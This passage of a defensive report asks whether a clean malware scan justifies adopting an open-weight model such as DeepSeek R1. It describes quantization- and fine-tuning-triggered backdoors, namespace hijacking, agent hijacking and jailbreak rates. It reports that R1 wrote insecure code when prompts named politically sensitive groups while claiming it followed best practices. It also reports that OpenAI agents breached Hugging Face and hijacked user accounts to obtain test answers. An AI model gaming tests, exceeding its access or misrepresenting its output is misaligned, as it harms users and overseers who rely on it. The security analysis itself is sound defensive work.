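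Microsoft later explained that it scans its highest-visibility models for malware, software vulnerabilities, backdoors and signs of tampering with the model's layers or tensors. For R1, it also had experts examine the source code and red teams attack the system. This is the most thorough check of R1 that any of these companies describes, since it covered both the code and the running model. Microsoft also concedes that no scan can detect all malicious action and advises customers to base their trust in a model primarily on their own view of its provider.

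Microsoft's "backdoor detection" looks for evidence such as arbitrary code execution and network calls, which is closer to what malware analysts mean by "backdoor" than to a learned trigger. An earlier announcement by Microsoft and HiddenLayer, which Hiep Dang of HiddenLayer co-wrote, lists the same four checks and attributes them to HiddenLayer's scanner. According to that announcement, the scanner didn't cover models that customers imported directly from Hugging Face, so a fine-tuned variant of R1 imported that way would not have received these checks.

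Amazon's public statements focus on the environment in which R1 runs. AWS says it scans model containers, the software packages in which models run, for vulnerabilities. In Bedrock, its service for hosted models, it also isolates the containers from the network to stop customers' data from leaving. Campus Technology's *AWS Offers DeepSeek-R1 as Fully Managed Serverless Model, Recommends Guardrails* (2025) describes encryption, access controls and content filters. None of these descriptions includes a search of R1's files or weights for hidden behaviour. Raina and colleagues describe the Guardian scan as a step that customers carry out when they import distilled versions themselves.

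Network isolation may protect a customer better than another file scan would. If hostile repository code got past the scans, isolation would make it harder for that code to send stolen data out. Isolation would not affect a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor acts through the answers the customer requests.

### CrowdStrike's study of politically sensitive terms

In November 2025, ten months after Guardian's clean result, the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests on the full 671-billion-parameter model, run directly so that the filters on DeepSeek's service couldn't affect the results.

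The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They combined each task with 121 versions of the system prompt. One version might describe the model as writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. These descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks. They sent each combination five times, for a total of 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model then scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5.

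With no added description, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. This rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found significant increases for mentions of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and of the Uyghurs. In one example, R1 wrote secure code for handling PayPal payments, but when the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly in the code, and the output still included a claim that the code followed PayPal's best practices.

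The Tibet figure is less precise than it looks because each system prompt produced only 250 answers. At 27.2%, 68 of them were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, a gap that large would occur by chance in one or two of 120 comparisons. The prompt also differs from the baseline in both the industrial control system and Tibet, so comparing the two figures doesn't separate their effects. The significant results include several groups the Chinese government is known to be sensitive about, which is better evidence because that pattern would be unlikely to occur by chance.

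The scoring could also introduce error. A human checked 85 of the answers, and the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference between prompts rather than create one. But if words such as "Tibet" in the code affected the scoring model's ratings, they could exaggerate the effect.

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1's reasoning contained a detailed plan for the task, but its answer was a one-line refusal. There was no outside filter, so CrowdStrike concluded that the behaviour must be in the weights and called it an "intrinsic kill switch". The distilled 70-billion-parameter version had much the same biases, and they were often more extreme.

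### Whether this behaviour is a backdoor

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply with them. R1 might then have learned negative associations with certain names, and these could have spread to unrelated work such as coding. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

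If that explanation is right, the insecure code is not what Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls a model backdoor, because nobody planted it deliberately. Most planted backdoors also do little or nothing without their trigger, whereas R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without the political terms, which raised the rate by about eight percentage points.

The refusals look more like a learned rule with a trigger, but they are hardly hidden, because the user sees them. "Learned bias" is a better name for both behaviours on the present evidence. Evidence of intent could change that, since a developer who deliberately trained in a weak bias could produce the same rates.

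What the effect is called makes little difference to a Tibetan organisation that uses R1 to write software. Guardian's scan could not have detected it, and Microsoft's trigger scanner might also have missed it, since it was tested only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. CrowdStrike found the effect by running the model thousands of times to test a particular suspicion.

### What CAISI tested

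The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, also tested how DeepSeek's models behave. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, covers R1, a later version called R1-0528, and DeepSeek-V3.1. CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The announcement is openly political, with praise for President Trump's AI policy and warnings about "adversary AI", but the security findings include specific rates:

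- With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

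R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the original R1 probably did no better on the first two tests. The jailbreaking result is consistent with Recon's "High Risk" rating.

The second finding concerns agent hijacking, which NIST describes as an attacker putting instructions into an email, website or other material that an agent will read. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, stole login details, and downloaded and ran malware. In a real deployment, that malware would run on the adopter's systems. It would come from the attacker rather than DeepSeek, so this could happen even if Protect AI was right that R1's files contained no remote code execution.

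## Whether a clean scan justifies adopting a model

Someone who reads that a scan found nothing usually wants to conclude that the model is safe to adopt. The conclusion follows only if five premises are true:

1. The scanner read every file that the loader will use.
2. The scanner would have recognised hostile code in those files.
3. The files in use are the files the scanner read.
4. A model without hostile code has no hostile behaviour.
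5. The model will run in the form it had at the time of the scan.

An adopter who is 95% sure of each of the five premises should be only about 77% sure that all five are true, if the doubts are independent (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

### Coverage, recognition and behaviour

Coverage is the easiest to check. The adopter lists the files the loader will open and looks for a verdict on each from a scanner that supports its format. The Hub's "safe" label does not count as such a verdict on its own.

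It is hard to know whether a scanner would recognize any hostile code in a particular model, since an adopter who already knew about the code wouldn't need a scanner. Published error rates give only a rough indication. A clean result makes it less likely that the model contains an attack, but nobody can say by exactly how much.

A model can behave in hostile ways even if it contains no hostile code. Microsoft treats malware and poisoned weights as separate threats and recommends malware scanning for the first. The agent in *SilentCall* contained no hostile code, yet it tried to upload credentials in at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026. Benchmark scores would not have exposed it either. Across 18 benchmarks, the poisoned versions of Qwen3-8B averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original. Trigger scanners help, but only with some kinds of backdoor.

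### When a repository changes after the scan

The publisher can change a repository after a scan. Protect AI warned of this with R1, and the Mir2k account did it when it made its chat templates malicious days after uploading them. Software that loads a model by name alone normally gets the newest revision, including any changes made since the scan.

Fixing the revision to a specific commit prevents the adopter from loading files that the publisher changed after the scan. Git calculates a commit's identifier from the contents of the files and the history behind them, so changing even one character in a template produces a different identifier. A branch name such as "main" doesn't give this protection, because the publisher can point it at a new commit at any time. For a large weights file, the commit holds a small pointer that includes the file's SHA-256 hash. The adopter can compare this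 with the hash of the downloaded copy, and a mismatch means that the file has changed or the download went wrong.

A pinned revision covers only the repository it belongs to. If the configuration refers to code in a second repository, that code needs its own pinned revision. Pinning also blocks legitimate corrections, so the adopter has to scan each update before changing the pinned revision.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) recommends that organisations with sensitive systems copy the repository to storage they control. If the organisation scans that copy and loads the model from it, later changes on the Hub have no effect. Somebody could still alter the internal copy, but a hash check before each load would detect the change.

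### When someone else takes over the account name

The Hub identifies a model by its publisher's account name and the model's own name. If an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again and recreate the model's old address. Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 found that this could give an attacker control of models that other people's software still requests.

Users would probably notice a simple deletion, because downloads fail until somebody claims the name. They might not notice if the model was transferred first. Suppose company A transfers its model to company B and then deletes its account. The Hub redirects requests for the old address to the new one, so downloads keep working. If an attacker then registers A's name and uploads a model under the old address, the attacker's repository takes precedence over the redirect. Users then download the attacker's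 files without having changed their own code.

Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI listed some models as verified for deployment although their publishers' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model that connected back to their servers, which gave them access to the container where Vertex AI ran it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models with reusable names. Google now checks daily for abandoned models, but in September 2025 the researchers still considered the problem unsolved for anyone who loads models by name.

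A list of approved publishers doesn't help here, because the attacker has an approved name. Pinning the download to a specific commit does help, because the attacker's repository either lacks that commit, so the download fails, or contains it with the original files.

### If an attacker breaches the Hub

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems through a malicious dataset. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking ability with their refusals reduced, and they apparently broke in to get the test's solutions. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July.

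Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 reported that the company had found no tampering with public models. According to the later timeline, the agent accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test.

The agent got far enough to make tampering a realistic concern. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that it obtained write permissions in Hugging Face's source-control system, although the company found no unauthorised change that reached users. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that published software packages matched their expected hashes, but that no outside investigator had confirmed the findings by late July. The agent was looking for test answers, and an attacker who wanted to alter popular models might have used the same access differently.

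The Hub supplies the file, its hash and its scan label. An attacker with enough control could change all three, and comparing a download with the Hub's hash would not reveal the change. The adopter needs evidence from another source, such as a scan on the organisation's own machine or a hash recorded earlier. Someone who had recorded a model's hashes in June could download the same revision in August and compare its hashes with the earlier ones, without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. Huang (2026) reports in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 200,000 companies use the platform, so one change to a popular model could affect many of them.

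An attacker who hijacks a publisher's account can replace its models without breaching the Hub. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes evidence that OpenAI's agents hijacked two user accounts in May and used them to probe Hugging Face's servers.

### Backdoors that appear after quantization

Quantization stores weights at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16, so that a model needs less memory. A simple version rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step size *s*:

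*ŵ* = *s* × round(*w* / *s*)

Quantization with a step of 0.1 rounds every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 to 0.3. Two models can therefore behave differently at full precision and become identical after quantization.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker trains a model to misbehave, then retrains it on clean data while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. If a weight is 0.31 and clean training would lower it to 0.22, the attacker stops it at 0.25, the bottom of that range. The published model behaves well, but quantizing it restores the misbehaving version, without any trigger phrase.

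The researchers tested this on models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. The altered models never confused friend and enemy at 16 bits, but after quantization they swapped the two in up to 85% of cases. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to learn. Dardini and colleagues also found that an attack built for one quantization method didn't always survive another, so the attack is less reliable when the attacker can't predict the adopter's method. But attackers can easily guess common defaults, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an attack aimed at GGUF quantization.

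Some programs quantize a model as they load it, leaving the file on disk unchanged. *AGENTQ* (2026) tested an agent with a request to calculate the return on an investment. At 16 bits, the agent made only the correct tool call in all ten runs. At 4 bits, it also made a hostile call in all ten, although the weights on disk were identical. The runs used a setting that removes most randomness, so they count for little more than one test, but they still show that a model can behave differently even when its file hash matches.

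An adopter also cannot rely on quantization to remove a backdoor. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports that a backdoor in PaliGemma, an image-and-text model, still worked 96% of the time at 4 bits, although it no longer activated at 8 bits. Some other altered models lost their backdoors but also stopped working properly on clean inputs; one content filter rated everything as safe.

Tanveer likewise found that rounding the weights changed how planted backdoors behaved, and recommends testing in the same program that will run the model. A file's name doesn't always match the format of its weights. One of Tanveer's exports was named for 8-bit rounding but stored its weights in 16-bit and 32-bit formats.

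Quantization matters less for a file scan, because rounding numbers doesn't add code. But converting a model to GGUF creates a new file with its own template, which needs its own check. The adopter also has to repeat any behavioural tests on the quantized model.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Fine-tuning can remove a crude learned backdoor, but an attacker can design one to stay inactive until the adopter fine-tunes the model. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes a version for networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales data using averages from training. The attacker plants a backdoor and then suppresses it, but leaves traces in the earlier layers. When the adopter fine-tunes the model, the averages change and disrupt the suppression, so the backdoor returns. Large language models generally use other kinds of normalisation, so this method doesn't apply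 to them directly.

*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies the idea to vision encoders, which turn images into numbers for other models to use. The attacker simulates the user's fine-tuning and looks for a trigger that works in the simulated fine-tuned models but not in the original. The attacker then trains the backdoor into the encoder and suppresses it before publishing the encoder. Some earlier attacks assumed that users would leave the encoder's layers unchanged, but this one targets users who retrain the whole model.

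The attacker still has to guess roughly how the user will fine-tune the model, and an unusual fine-tuning run might not activate the backdoor. But before fine-tuning, even someone who tried the correct trigger on the published model would see nothing wrong. Adopters therefore need to test for hidden behaviour after fine-tuning, since a clean result beforehand is little evidence that the fine-tuned model is safe.

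### What other controls add

Model signing helps establish where files came from. The publisher calculates a hash for each file and signs the list with a secret key, and the adopter checks the signature with the matching public key. This would expose changes made by a breached host or by the new owner of an abandoned name, as long as the adopter got the public key from somewhere other than the repository. A valid signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest, and anyone who stole the secret key could sign malicious files that pass the check. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the agent in the July intrusion found a key for signing identity tokens and could then create tokens that looked genuine.

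Loading a model in isolation limits what hostile code can do. Hugging Face's dataset-processing program held cloud keys and a database password, and the agent read them without running any code. Delinea concludes that a flaw that lets an attacker read files exposes at least every credential the program holds. A model loader usually needs no credentials or network access once the files are on the machine. Code can sometimes escape from a container, though, and isolation doesn't stop a backdoor in the model's weights.

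Converting a model to safetensors removes pickle instructions from the weights file. The converter has to open the pickle file once, so the conversion should run on an isolated machine with PyTorch's weights-only mode switched on. The new file contains the same weights, so any backdoor in them remains. The publisher's signature doesn't cover the new file's hash, so the adopter has to record that hash.

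**Monitoring a model in use** can catch behaviour that earlier tests missed. *SilentCall* includes a monitor that inspects an agent's tool calls before they run. A small classifier checks every call in about 4 milliseconds and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. On 10,007 calls, the monitor caught all the hostile ones and flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would cause about 17 false alarms a day.

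All the hostile calls in that test contained the same upload command, so the monitor may do worse against other attacks. It doesn't need access to the weights, and it can still check the calls after the model is quantized or fine-tuned. Reading the agent's own account of its work can't replace the monitor, because the poisoned agents' replies never mentioned the upload in the main test. A tool-call monitor can't catch harm in the text itself, such as a false translation.

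### How much weight to give scanning

The main argument for scanning is that it is fast. At PickleScan's speed of 0.21 seconds per file, one machine can check 10,000 files in 35 minutes. Scanning catches plainly malicious files, which attackers do upload, and it can find a forgotten pickle file in a repository that seemed to contain only safetensors. Even a scanner that missed a fifth of attacks would stop the rest before anyone opened the files.

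The case for treating scanning as secondary is that an adopter can remove most of what a scanner looks for. Accepting only safetensors weights, using the library's own architecture code and supplying a trusted chat template leaves the publisher very few ways to run code, so scanner errors matter much less. Isolation limits the damage from anything that remains, including flaws in the loader, and staff don't have to investigate false alarms.

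For common architectures, the case for banning pickle files is stronger than the case for relying on a scan. Few popular recent repositories still contain pickle files, so a ban would exclude little. A scan still takes little effort and can confirm that nobody has broken the rule. Scanning matters more for a model that exists only in pickle, or for a new architecture that needs the publisher's code.

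*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in five countries published in April 2024, advises organisations to inspect an imported model in a secure development area before running it in their main environment. It recommends scanning the model with approved AI-specific scanners where these exist, and using signatures and checksums to confirm where the files came from and that nobody has changed them. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't set an acceptable error rate for scanners.

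### A worked check of one repository

Suppose a company wants a model to draft replies to customers. It has found a fine-tuned version of a well-known eight-billion-parameter model, from a publisher it doesn't know. The repository contains safetensors weights, an older pickle copy, a configuration with no `auto_map` entry, and tokenizer files with a chat template. The company plans to run the model as a 4-bit GGUF file.

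1. **Fix the source.** The company records the full commit identifier and checks that the model's address doesn't redirect to another account.
2. **Download only what it needs.** It leaves out the pickle copy and saves the other files on a machine without credentials. It compares their hashes with the Hub's, stores its own record and disconnects the machine from the network.
3. **Inspect the local copy.** The scanner finds nothing, and every file has either a verdict from a scanner that supports it or a review by a person. The reviewer sees that the chat template differs from the original developer's by one line, which adds today's date to the system message. This is probably harmless, but a date can also be a trigger, so the company uses the original template.
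4. **Load the model offline.** It loads with `trust_remote_code` off, which confirms that it doesn't need the publisher's code.
5. **Make the file for deployment.** The company converts and quantizes the weights with its own tools, checks that the GGUF file has no unexplained bytes at the end and records the new hash.
6. **Test that file.** Staff run it in the program that will serve customers, using typical requests and several different dates. They compare its answers with those of the original developer's model, quantized in the same way.

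If nothing unusual turns up, the company has good reason to think the publisher's code won't run on its machines. It has much weaker evidence that the weights contain no backdoor, because its tests covered only a few of the possible triggers. It can reasonably let the model draft replies if the model has no tools and an employee approves each message. If the company later wants the model to issue refunds on its own, it needs a new assessment and a monitor on every tool call. It may do better to choose a model from a publisher it has more reason to trust.
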